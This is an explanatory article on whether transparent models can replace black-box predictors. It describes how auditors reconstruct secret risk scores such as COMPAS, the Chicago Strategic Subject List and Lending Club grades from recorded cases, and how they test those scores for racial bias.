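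Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain how noisy data leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's errors more variable, so a model that fits its training data well does worse on new cases. Analysts who check their models on held-out data notice this and switch to a simpler family, where a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one. When the researchers randomly flipped labels in four real data sets, the tree depth that did best on held-out data decreased. Across 19 data sets, the share of nearly optimal models, called the Rashomon ratio, was larger for shallower trees and for linear models with fewer inputs.

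A large Rashomon ratio among short trees doesn't show that short trees are good enough, because most of them could be about as accurate as the best short tree while all of them are less accurate than the network. The case for replacing the network depends on the simpler models doing as well on held-out data, which the analyst has to check for each problem. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

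Noise also increases how much the predictions of good models can differ. The researchers proved an upper limit on the average disagreement between the distinct sets of predictions made by models in a Rashomon set. With θ at one percentage point, the limit is about 8% of cases if the best model is wrong 2% of the time, and about 35% if it is wrong 20% of the time. When they added noise to 12 data sets, actual disagreement rose in most of them. So while noise makes a black box easy to replace, it also makes an accurate replacement a worse guide to what the black box did.

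### What the benchmarks show

Rudin came to this view through practical work. From 2007 she helped predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, using typed trouble tickets and records of electrical equipment dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs to predict the log-odds of an event. But power engineers could understand the logistic regression model, and their comments helped her team fix problems in the data, which improved the predictions.

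Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because he compared complex models with linear ones and with trees grown greedily, one split at a time. Unlike a linear model, an additive model can let the risk of rearrest fall with age and then level off. Programs can now also search for the best whole tree of a given size. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which this improved accuracy on new cases by a few percentage points. Rudin concludes that small additive models and small optimised trees are enough for most noisy problems. She writes that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems" and that they cannot do so.

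TabArena, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, tests this claim. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets and kept 51. They excluded data generated by a deterministic formula and tables derived from images, which removes many of the problems that Rudin's argument does not cover. They rank models by Elo, a rating system from chess, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of data sets. They also report *improvability*, which is how much lower the best method's error was than the model's on each data set, averaged across data sets.

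*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 99 entries as of late October 2026. The table shows six of them. The boosted trees, additive model and linear model are the tuned versions, each averaging several fitted models.

| Model | Kind | Elo | Expected wins against the additive model | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
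| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 | 97% | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | additive model | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | many trees | 1,000 | 19% | 28.0% |
| Linear model | linear score | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

The additive model easily beats the default random forest and is not far behind boosted trees, which were the usual choice for tabular data until recently. But the best foundation models should beat it on nearly every data set, and their lead has grown. On the first leaderboard, in June 2025, the additive model's improvability was 14.4% and the leading model was 277 Elo points ahead of it. The lead is now 703 points. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks another variant, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, above the version in the table. Given these results, Rudin's claim that complex networks cannot do better on such problems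 looks too strong.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets, except where the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. That may hold for networks trained from scratch on each data set, but it is doubtful for foundation models, which Erickson and colleagues found to be strongest on small data sets.

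The benchmark does not show how much accuracy a given institution would lose. Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. Improvability compares each model with whichever of 99 entries did best on a data set, so it includes some luck. The 51 data sets range from credit card defaults, which depend on people's lives, to the strength of concrete, which depends mostly on the recipe. If Rudin is right, the gap should be much smaller for the defaults than for the concrete, but an average over both cannot test this. The table also omits the small optimised trees and scorecards that she recommends.

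The gap varies between studies. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUROC of 0.917 and an additive model reached 0.900. If error is one minus AUROC, as on TabArena for two-way outcomes, the black box had 17% less error. In the heart attack survey, the best of the ten models had only 0.6% less error than the additive model, and logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.8405. Removing two inputs that reveal an existing diagnosis, a record of heart disease and a chest scan, lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. But the foundation models in that study were older than the current leaders, so a newer one might have had a larger lead over the additive model.

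### Images and language

Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems. Image recognition is different because if a photograph contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair", and a model that recognises chairs better will keep its advantage on new photographs. She puts language in the same category as image recognition and accepts that complex networks dominate both fields.

Noise probably doesn't fully explain why simple models do poorly on language. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem, because several different words could often come next, yet large networks do it far better than any short formula. The other requirement, that some simple model come close to the complicated one, is not met. The meaning of a pixel or letter depends on many others, and small trees and additive models do worst when this is the case. A short model might still work on inputs that a person can understand,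 such as "the message asks for money", but something has to extract those inputs from the text first.

### Replacing the black box or keeping it

Semenova and colleagues conclude that institutions should prioritize interpretable models for high-stakes decisions in criminal justice, healthcare and lending. They reject the premise that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in such noisy fields. A transparent model also makes some faults easier to find. In the heart attack study, a single threshold detected 75% of women's heart attacks and 89% of men's. The additive model helped explain this gap by showing that sex affected its predictions partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing those terms and the model's baseline for each sex. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well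 for a boosted-tree model, which is too complex to read, so closing the gap didn't require a transparent model.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* supports keeping the black box where it predicts better and explaining it from outside. It measures what the explanations miss by turning them into a predictor and comparing that predictor with the black box. The difference was small on the data sets it used. But as with any surrogate, a close match doesn't prove that the explanations name the right inputs. Vidal and Ferry prefer transparent models whenever possible, but think that complex models predict better in many situations.

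Much of this dispute is about the accuracy gap between the two models, which an institution can measure on its own data. On TabArena, an explainable boosting machine with default settings took about five seconds to train per thousand cases. If the transparent model predicts as well as the black box, as in the heart attack survey, accuracy is no reason to keep the black box. If the gap is more like 0.900 against 0.917, the black box correctly orders 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of people. The institution then has to decide whether that improvement is worth giving up a model whose reasons it can read directly. The answer may differ between a cancer screening programme, where doctors follow up each alarm with further tests, and a parole board, where a prisoner may have no way to discover a mistake except through the model's reasons.

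An outside auditor usually can't choose to replace a black-box model with a simple one. A replacement can improve future decisions, but it doesn't show why the old model refused someone a loan last year. For example, some simple models predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, but they don't show how COMPAS calculates its scores.

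## Auditing a secret score from recorded cases

An auditor who cannot query a secret score may still have a file of past cases, for instance from a public-records request, that lists each person's inputs, score and outcome. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) showed how to audit a score using only such a file in *Distill-and-Compare*.

The auditor fits one additive model to the recorded scores and another to the real outcomes, then subtracts one model's curve from the other's for each input. The model of the scores, called the *mimic model*, is an ordinary surrogate. The *outcome model* is a transparent risk model that the auditor builds without the company's help. Where the curves differ, the score assigns more or less risk than the recorded outcomes support. The auditor doesn't have to decide beforehand which inputs or groups to examine.

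### Two models from one file

For a borrower with inputs x, let S(x) be the lender's score and Ŝ(x) the surrogate's estimate of it. Let O(x) be 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid, and let p(x) be the outcome model's probability of default. With T borrowers in the file, the two models minimise

```
surrogate:      (1/T) × Σ ( S(x) − Ŝ(x) )²
outcome model: −(1/T) × Σ [ O(x) × ln p(x) + (1 − O(x)) × ln(1 − p(x)) ]
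```

The outcome model's loss is larger when the model gave a low probability to what happened. A borrower who defaulted adds 0.22 to the loss if the model put the risk of default at 80%, and 1.61 if it put the risk at 20%.

Suppose the two models have these curves for debt, in log-odds:

| Debt (% of income) | Surrogate | Outcome model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
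| 60 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 |

The score agrees with the outcomes up to a debt of 40%, but at 60% it puts the odds of default 1.8 times too high. The auditor should still be careful, because the lender knows the outcomes of only the loans it made. If it refused most people with heavy debts, the few it accepted may have been unusually reliable in ways the file doesn't record.

The surrogate and the outcome model must belong to the same class, and that class must allow comparison. Two additive models each have a debt curve, so an auditor can subtract one curve from the other, but there is no obvious way to subtract two decision trees, which may test different inputs in a different order. If the auditor fitted straight lines to the scores and curves to the outcomes, some of the differences would come only from that mismatch. Tan and colleagues also fit both models to the same people and inputs,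 and choose the most flexible class that is still readable. A difference is informative about the score only if the surrogate is faithful and the outcome model is accurate.

### Putting scores and outcomes on one scale

A score from 0 to 500 isn't in log-odds, and equal steps in the score may not correspond to equal steps in risk. With the Chicago Police score, for example, risk barely changes up to a score of about 350 and then rises sharply. The company may have stretched the part of the scale it cares about most, or the people in the file may differ from those it used to build the score.

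Tan and colleagues therefore *calibrate* the scores before fitting the surrogate. They assume that a higher score should never mean a lower risk, and learn a rising curve that converts each score into the log-odds of the outcome among people with that score. If 2% of borrowers with a score of 300 default and 12% of those with a score of 400 do, these scores become −3.9 and −2.0. Two of the four scoring systems they studied needed this step.

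If a score exaggerates everyone's risk, calibration removes the exaggeration, so the subtraction can no longer reveal it. An earlier draft, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation* (2018), instead subtracted each curve's average and divided by its standard deviation. This preserves a curve's shape but not its size, so a steep straight line and a shallow one become identical.

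### Separating differences from noise

Two curves fitted to limited data will differ somewhat by chance. To estimate how much, Tan and colleagues set aside 15% of the file for testing, split the rest many times into training and validation sets, fit both models to each split and average the curves. They then repeat the whole procedure with new test sets. The variation among these averages gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference at any value of an input:

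```
difference ± 1.96 × √( Var(surrogate) + Var(outcome model) − 2 × Cov )
```

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two curves tend to rise and fall together from split to split. Suppose the difference is 0.3, the curves have standard errors of 0.10 and 0.15, and their covariance is 0.009. The interval runs from 0.06 to 0.54, so the difference is statistically significant. With no covariance, it would run from −0.05 to 0.65. Using the same splits for both models therefore helps the auditor detect real differences.

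Each interval covers only one value of one input. An auditor who checks 60 ages at the 95% level should expect about three to look different by chance, even if the score and the outcomes agree at every age. Tan and colleagues' variance estimate tends to be too large, which reduces the number of false differences.

The usual way to get intervals for these models is to refit them on many resamples, which *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) criticises as slow and only heuristically justified. Fang and colleagues instead average the small trees behind each curve rather than adding them up. This let them prove that the errors in each curve approach a normal distribution as the data grow, and calculate intervals without refitting. But they assume that the true relationship is additive apart from random noise. A secret score may combine inputs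 in ways that no additive model can match, and those mismatches aren't random. Their intervals also cover one model at a time, so an auditor comparing two models would still have to work out the covariance between them.

### Two scores with known ingredients

Tan and colleagues checked the method on two scores whose inputs are public. One estimates whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for sights or sounds of criminal activity and one for a suspicious bulge. Using 126,457 stops with 40 inputs, the surrogate recovered these three coefficients and gave every other input zero. This was an easy test because the score is a simple sum of recorded inputs, and a linear model matched it just as well.

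The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* was a harder test. Until 2019, it gave people with arrest records a score from 0 to 500 for their risk of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. The city said the score used eight inputs, including age at the latest arrest, the number of times a person had been shot and gang affiliation. Tan and colleagues' data also contained eight variables that the score did not use, among them race and sex. They trained the surrogate on all 16. Its curves showed clear effects for the eight variables that the score used and were almost flat for the rest.

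Reporters had copied the same score with a linear regression for The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017). They found that each decade of age lowered the score by about 40 points. Gang affiliation had barely any effect, although it was one of the eight official inputs. A flat curve for an input therefore can't show whether the input is unused or just has little effect. The developers later dropped gang affiliation from the score, so an audit of recorded scores describes only the version that produced them.

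The outcome model gave weight to the eight inputs the score doesn't use, so they could have improved the score's predictions. But including them also changes the outcome model's curves for the other eight inputs, which complicates the comparison. The draft recommends fitting the outcome model twice, once with every input and once with only those the score uses.

### How close the copies came

The table gives the surrogate's root mean squared error, in points of the original score, and the outcome model's AUROC. The random forest shows roughly how well a more flexible model can do with the same inputs.

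| Score and scale | Measure | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-frisk, 0–5 | Surrogate's error | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Outcome model's AUROC | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Chicago Police, 0–500 | Surrogate's error | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| | Outcome model's AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Lending Club, 2–36 | Surrogate's error | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
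| | Outcome model's AUROC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The linear surrogate matches the Chicago score almost as closely as the additive one does, so the score's formula may be quite simple. The forest matches it more closely than either, which suggests that the score also combines inputs in ways that curves and pair terms do not capture.

Lending Club was an online company that arranged loans between individuals and graded each loan from A1 to G5, with five steps per letter. The additive surrogate's typical error is about half a letter grade. The forest is hardly more accurate, so a more complicated surrogate probably wouldn't help much.

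Tan and colleagues used loans from 2007 to 2011 whose outcomes were known. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than for later ones. This pattern was much weaker in the surrogate. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have updated its model cautiously, with some delay. Hindsight could also explain the difference, because the outcome model learned from defaults that hadn't yet happened when Lending Club graded the loans.

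The draft reports that Lending Club's score apparently ignored applicants' income and the purpose of the loan, although both helped predict default. Tan and colleagues suspected that the company distrusted income because applicants reported it themselves. But the surrogate also used the loan's interest rate, which Lending Club set largely according to the grade. If the surrogate can predict the grade from the interest rate, income adds little to its predictions, whether or not the company used income. Before fitting a surrogate, an auditor should remove any input that the company calculated from the score.

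### Testing for an input missing from the file

If the file lacks an input that the score uses, the surrogate will make errors that adding more cases can't fix. If the missing input also predicts the outcome, the outcome model will tend to make its larger errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore test whether the sizes of the two models' errors are correlated.

Suppose eight borrowers have the same income and debt, and the file doesn't record missed payments. The lender's network gives a 10% risk to the six who have missed none and a 70% risk to the two who have missed three. Since the eight look identical in the file, the surrogate gives them all the average score, 25%. Three of them defaulted, so the outcome model gives them all a risk of 37.5%.

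| Borrowers | Missed payments (not in file) | Network's risk | Surrogate's error | What happened | Outcome model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0 | 10% | 15 points | repaid | 37.5 points |
| One | 0 | 10% | 15 points | defaulted | 62.5 points |
| Two | 3 | 70% | 45 points | defaulted | 62.5 points |

Counting each borrower once, the correlation between the two columns of errors is about 0.75. If the file recorded missed payments, the surrogate could match the network exactly and the correlation would disappear.

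The test can overlook a missing input. If four of the eight people had missed three payments, the average score would be 40% and the surrogate would be off by 30 points for everybody. Because the errors would all be the same size, their size couldn't correlate with anything. The test also can't detect an input that affects the score but doesn't help predict the outcome, which is the kind of input an auditor would most want to find.

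A positive correlation doesn't prove that an input is missing either. Both models may predict poorly for the same people because the score and the outcomes depend on a combination of recorded inputs that additive models can't represent.

For Lending Club and the stop-and-frisk score, Tan and colleagues could not distinguish the correlation from zero. For Chicago it was at most 0.03, and only COMPAS showed clear signs of a missing input. Lending Club may still have used information that isn't in the file, since even the random forest missed the grade by half a letter, but the result suggests that any such information did little to predict default.

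### Why race goes into the surrogate

Tan and colleagues include race and sex in both models even if the company doesn't use them. Leaving race out of a credit model doesn't make the model unbiased, because income, education and other inputs are correlated with race, and the outcomes it learned from may reflect discrimination. The omission mainly spreads the bias across many inputs, which makes it harder to find. Including race in the surrogate can bring some of this bias together in one curve.

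That curve is easy to misread. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two problems with regression tests for discrimination that also apply here. *Omitted-variable bias* arises when the file lacks a relevant input. Suppose the network doesn't use race but adds 1 to the log-odds of anyone who has missed a payment, and the file doesn't record missed payments. If 40% of group A and 20% of group B have missed one, and the groups are otherwise alike, the surrogate will give group A log-odds 0.2 higher than group B.

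If the surrogate fits well, a non-zero race curve shows that people of different races with the same recorded inputs received different scores on average. The curve doesn't prove that race was an input. If the auditor knows that the company didn't use race, the curve is a reason to look for an unrecorded input or a combination of recorded inputs that the surrogate can't represent.

*Included-variable bias* is the opposite problem. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which American lenders denied mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. If the file records each applicant's neighbourhood, that input can account for all the refusals and leave the race curve flat. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat a flat race curve as a sign that the score has no racial bias, even an indirect one. Subtracting the curves could still expose redlining if living in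 those neighbourhoods didn't predict default, but the difference would appear under neighbourhood instead of race.

A difference between the two race curves isn't necessarily evidence of unfairness either. The draft treats equal curves as the hypothesis of "no bias", so Chicago's score could fail the test because it ignores race and sex, while the outcome model gave them weight. A score that predicts arrests can also have the same race curve as the outcomes, and so appear unbiased, if the police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour.

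Jung and colleagues propose *risk-adjusted regression* instead. The analyst estimates each person's risk from all the inputs, including race, and then compares how often the groups received a decision at the same level of risk. Neighbourhood can then justify a difference in decisions only as far as it predicts risk. Finally, the analyst checks how sensitive the result is to unrecorded factors. In data on 2.2 million police stops in New York, officers searched black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with a similar estimated chance of carrying one. The gap was substantially larger than in a standard regression that controlled for every recorded input. An auditor using Distill-and-Compare already has an outcome model that can estimate risk.

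### New uses of scores and outcomes

In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) build a single additive model from both a black box and real outcomes. They extract a curve for each input and each pair of inputs from a black box that predicts death within a year of a heart transplant, then use the real outcomes to decide which curves to keep and how much weight to give each. They tested this on five source models with records of 50,356 patients. All five transparent versions met the researchers' criterion of keeping at least 90% of the source model's ability, beyond chance, to rank patients by risk. But the method requires query access to the black box. It is also meant to replace the black box, so it drops effects that the outcomes don't support, which may be the ones an auditor wants to find.

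If an auditor only wants to measure a gap between groups, recorded scores can be much more useful than recorded decisions alone. In one experiment in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an audit needed 2,349 cases on average when it used only the model's decisions, but 708 when it used the log-odds. However, a gap in log-odds is only a proxy for the gap in decisions.

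In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) also work from recorded inputs, predictions and outcomes, but they don't copy the score. They train a random forest to predict the outcome and put two people in the same "pocket" if many of its trees sort them into the same leaf. On a separate sample, they compare the average prediction in each pocket with the average outcome. Their confidence intervals hold for all the tested pockets together, which reduces the risk of chance findings. The audit shows where a score is wrong but not which inputs caused the error, and it can miss errors that depend on inputs unrelated to the outcome.

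They applied this to synthetic data based on a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. After they converted the score into a predicted number of chronic illnesses, the average prediction was 1.35, close to the observed average of 1.36. But it predicted 0.78 too few illnesses for the one-third of patient records with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too many for healthier patients.

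The score also underestimated Black patients' illnesses by 0.65 more than White patients', partly because 49% of Black patients' records were in the high-blood-pressure pocket, compared with 33% of White patients'. Within that pocket, the gap was still 0.61.

An audit that used medical costs as the outcome would have missed this. The original score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients. Distill-and-Compare has the same weakness, because if the outcome the auditor chooses is biased, its outcome model will be biased too.

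## Three reconstructions of the COMPAS risk score

Tan and colleagues also tried Distill-and-Compare on COMPAS, with much less success than on the Chicago score. Other groups have used the same public records to work out how COMPAS calculates its scores, and they disagree about whether race plays a part. Much of the disagreement comes from inputs missing from the records.

### What the company has published

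Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. The software gives defendants one score for their risk of any new offence and another for violent offences. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the software compares each person's raw score with those of a reference group of offenders and reports a number from 1 to 10. A score of 4 means about 60% of the reference group look riskier and 30% look less risky. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 are medium and 8 to 10 are high. Each agency chooses its own reference group, so the same raw score could be a 4 in one place and a 6 in another.

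The full questionnaire has 137 items, so critics have often described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* rejects this description. It explains that most of the items assess a defendant's needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, quote a formula for the violent score from a later version of the guide, which amounts to:

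```
violent score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest
                + w₃ × history of violence
                + w₄ × vocation and education
                + w₅ × history of noncompliance
```

The guide doesn't give the weights. The last three terms are *subscales*, each combining several questionnaire items in a way the company hasn't published. The formula has five inputs if each subscale counts as one, but it draws on up to 26 questionnaire items.

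### Three copies of one county's scores

The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request. The county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Three groups used these scores in different ways:

| | ProPublica | Tan and colleagues | Rudin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output they copied | low, or medium to high | score from 1 to 10 | raw score |
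| How they modelled age | three bands | a free curve | a curve through the lowest scores |
| What they concluded about race | Black defendants score higher than white defendants with the same recorded inputs | Black defendants score higher than outcomes support | at most a weak effect beyond age and criminal history |

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. Leaving out the terms for other ethnic groups, the formula is:

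```
log-odds of a medium or high score =
    −1.526 + 0.477 if Black
    + 1.308 if under 25  − 1.356 if over 45
    + 0.269 × number of earlier offences
    + 0.221 if female    − 0.311 if the charge is a misdemeanour
    + 0.686 if arrested again within two years
```

ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, with other factors held equal. That figure applies to the formula's baseline case, a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier offences and has no new arrest within two years. His chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With five earlier offences, his chance is 45% if he is white and 57% if he is Black, a relative increase of 26%.

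COMPAS could not have used the last input, new arrests, because they happen after scoring. ProPublica included it to check whether the difference in scores merely reflected a difference in reoffending. The formula is therefore more a test for unequal treatment than a copy of COMPAS.

ProPublica calculated its best-known figures directly from recorded scores and outcomes, not from the regression. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. Flaws in the surrogate can't affect these rates, but they still depend on the accuracy of the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the files that ProPublica built to track reoffending over two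 years, which could affect any result that relies on those outcomes.

Tan and colleagues' surrogate and outcome model agreed closely on the effect of earlier offences. But the surrogate assigned more risk than the outcome model to Black defendants and to women, and less to white defendants and to men. At ages 18 and 19, the surrogate's risk was low, while the outcome model's was at its highest. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so both models' estimates are uncertain at those ages.

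The surrogate was also a poor copy. Its typical error was 2.01 points on the ten-point scale, and neither pair terms (2.00) nor a random forest (2.02) did much better. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, an error of 2 points would mean an R² of only about 0.5. A shortage of cases doesn't seem to be the reason. The error fell only from 2.00 to 1.98 when Tan and colleagues added 3,000 people with known scores but unknown outcomes, and it rose only to 2.1 when they trained on just 1,000 people. Their test for missing inputs gave a correlation between 0.10 and 0.13, well above the values for the other three scores they studied.

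### The missing answers

The company's documentation supports the suspicion that inputs are missing. Rudin and colleagues added probation records from the county clerk to ProPublica's file, then counted how many items of each subscale they could calculate:

| Subscale | Score that uses it | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | general | 4 of 4 |
| History of violence | violent | 8 of 9 |
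| History of noncompliance | violent | 3 of 5 |
| Vocation and education | both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | general | 0 of 10 |

No outsider has the 22 items in the last two subscales. The COMPAS form includes a question about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage compared with others. If Black defendants in Broward County more often reported difficulty finding work, and COMPAS adds risk for this, a surrogate without the answer will attribute some of that risk to race, which is another case of omitted-variable bias.

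The models built by ProPublica and by Tan and colleagues can show that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants with similar recorded histories, but not that COMPAS uses race. Questionnaire answers missing from the data could explain the whole difference, though a court might still object to a score that rises because someone can't find well-paid work.

ProPublica's regression also groups ages into bands, so it treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, although Rudin and colleagues estimate that age alone makes their raw scores differ by about 0.8. If Black defendants within a band are younger on average, the race coefficient includes some of the effect of age. But Tan and colleagues' surrogate had a full age curve and still rated Black defendants as riskier than the outcomes supported, so the bands are probably not the whole explanation.

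### Reading age off the lowest scores

Rudin and colleagues tried to get around the missing answers by looking for people whose answers add nothing to their scores. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this could work. Suppose a secret score falls by 0.05 for each year of age and rises with answers that aren't in the file. Younger people tend to give riskier answers.

| | Age 20 | Age 40 | Apparent change per year |
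|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of age in the secret formula | −1.0 | −2.0 | −0.050 |
| Average effect of the missing answers | +1.0 | +0.5 | |
| Average score | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.075 |
| Lowest score, if someone of each age has no risky answers | −1.0 | −2.0 | −0.050 |
| Lowest score, if every 40-year-old's answers add at least 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −0.035 |

An ordinary surrogate overstates the effect of age by half because it fits the average scores. The lowest score at each age shows the correct effect, as long as the data include someone of each age who gave no answers that raise the score.

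For the real score, the method needs four assumptions:

1. The raw score is a sum of separate terms for age, age at first arrest and each subscale.
2. No subscale ever lowers the score.
3. Among people of the same age, the lowest score belongs to someone whose first arrest was at their current age and whose subscales add nothing.
4. For most ages, the file contains such a person.

The first three assumptions describe the formula, and only the company can confirm them. They fit the published documentation, but an undisclosed reduction in the score for completing drug treatment, for example, would violate the second. Outsiders can check the fourth assumption fully for criminal involvement and partly for violence and noncompliance, and it seems to hold there. They can't check it for the 22 missing items, but Rudin and colleagues think it is plausible because most items have only a few possible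 answers and the lowest-risk answer, such as having a job, is often common.

The lowest general scores did not lie on a straight line, as the published formula would require. Rudin and colleagues approximated them with three segments:

```
up to age 33.27:          −0.056 × age − 0.181
from 33.27 to 49.82:      −0.033 × age − 0.961
from 49.82:               −0.021 × age − 1.534
```

Each additional year of age therefore lowers the score more than twice as much at 25 as at 55. The violent score falls by 0.205 per year before about age 22 and by 0.026 per year after about 48, a nearly eightfold difference. The general curve is based on 100 people, roughly two for each year of age between 18 and 70. It also combines the effects of current age and age at first arrest, because the two ages are equal for the people who determine the curve.

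This curve seems to contradict Tan and colleagues' surrogate, which gave 18- and 19-year-olds low risk. Both could be right if the youngest defendants have fewer risky answers on the missing items, such as those about drugs. Their average scores would then be low even though COMPAS adds the most for their age.

### Does the remainder depend on race?

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each person's general score, then trained several models to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Adding race lowered the error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562 and that of boosted trees from 0.521 to 0.506. The researchers concluded that race may be related to COMPAS scores only through its links with age and criminal history. Their stronger hypothesis was that any further dependence on race is weak at most.

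The first conclusion is well supported, because a model without race predicts the remainder almost as well as one with it. The stronger hypothesis is less secure, because even a sizeable effect may reduce the error only slightly. If a model ignores a constant difference b between two equally large groups, its mean squared error rises by b²/4. The linear model's improvement corresponds to a difference of about 0.22 in the raw score. On the researchers' curve, four years of age make as much difference for a defendant under 33. This estimate is rough, and the missing answers could account for the difference, but the effect isn't obviously weak.

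Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remainder. Rudin and colleagues warn that COMPAS may instead depend heavily on answers that reflect poverty, so their analysis doesn't show that the score is unbiased. They also found people with long records and very low scores, including one person with 22 arrests and 40 charges who received a violence risk score of 1. If their assumptions are right, such scores suggest that someone entered the wrong data. But a rule that lowers some people's scores would also explain them, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is correct.

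### The company's replies

Northpointe argued in a 37-page critique that ProPublica had neglected the difference in reoffending rates between Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest within two years. With rates this different, the same score can correspond to nearly the same chance of a new arrest in both groups and still produce more false alarms in one of them. Among people with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest.

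ProPublica replied that its regression had already adjusted for reoffending. Northpointe considered that regression misspecified, and there is good reason to doubt the adjustment. Suppose one person has a 60% risk of arrest and another 30%, and neither is arrested again within two years. The regression treats their outcomes as equal, although an accurate score should rate the first person higher. If one group has more high-risk people, some of that difference will remain in the race coefficient. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and did not show that COMPAS was racially biased.

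An earlier draft by Rudin's group, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), shows that age alone can produce unequal error rates. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. A rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under had a false-alarm rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The draft's abstract calls this rule as "unfair" as COMPAS, but COMPAS had a gap of 22 points in ProPublica's figures. The draft also cites a simple model, based on age and earlier offences, with error rates as unequal as those of COMPAS.

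The company also responded to the age analysis. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote its representatives, Jackson and Mendoza, who called the guide's formula "clearly informal" and said that transformations of the inputs were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this to mean that COMPAS may transform age, as they had conjectured. The reply supports their claim that the effect of age is not linear, but it doesn't confirm their particular curve.

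Two of the company's other objections concern the analysis of the remainder. The company pointed out that when Rudin and colleagues tested whether the remainder still depended on age, they removed current age from their models but kept age at first arrest, which carries some of the same information. They answered that they could find no effect of age at first arrest either. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When the researchers counted arrests instead, the relationship between criminal history and the lowest remaining scores became somewhat clearer. Their earlier finding that criminal history matters little may therefore be partly a result of poor data.

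### Short models that predict as well

Rudin and colleagues cite several studies, some of them on the Broward data, in which simple models predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS or complex machine-learning models. A program called CORELS, which searches for accurate short rule lists, produced this one:

```
IF    age 19–20 and male
   OR age 21–22 with 2–3 earlier offences
   OR more than 3 earlier offences
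THEN  predict arrest
ELSE  predict no arrest
```

They don't recommend using it, but they point out that anyone can read and criticise it.

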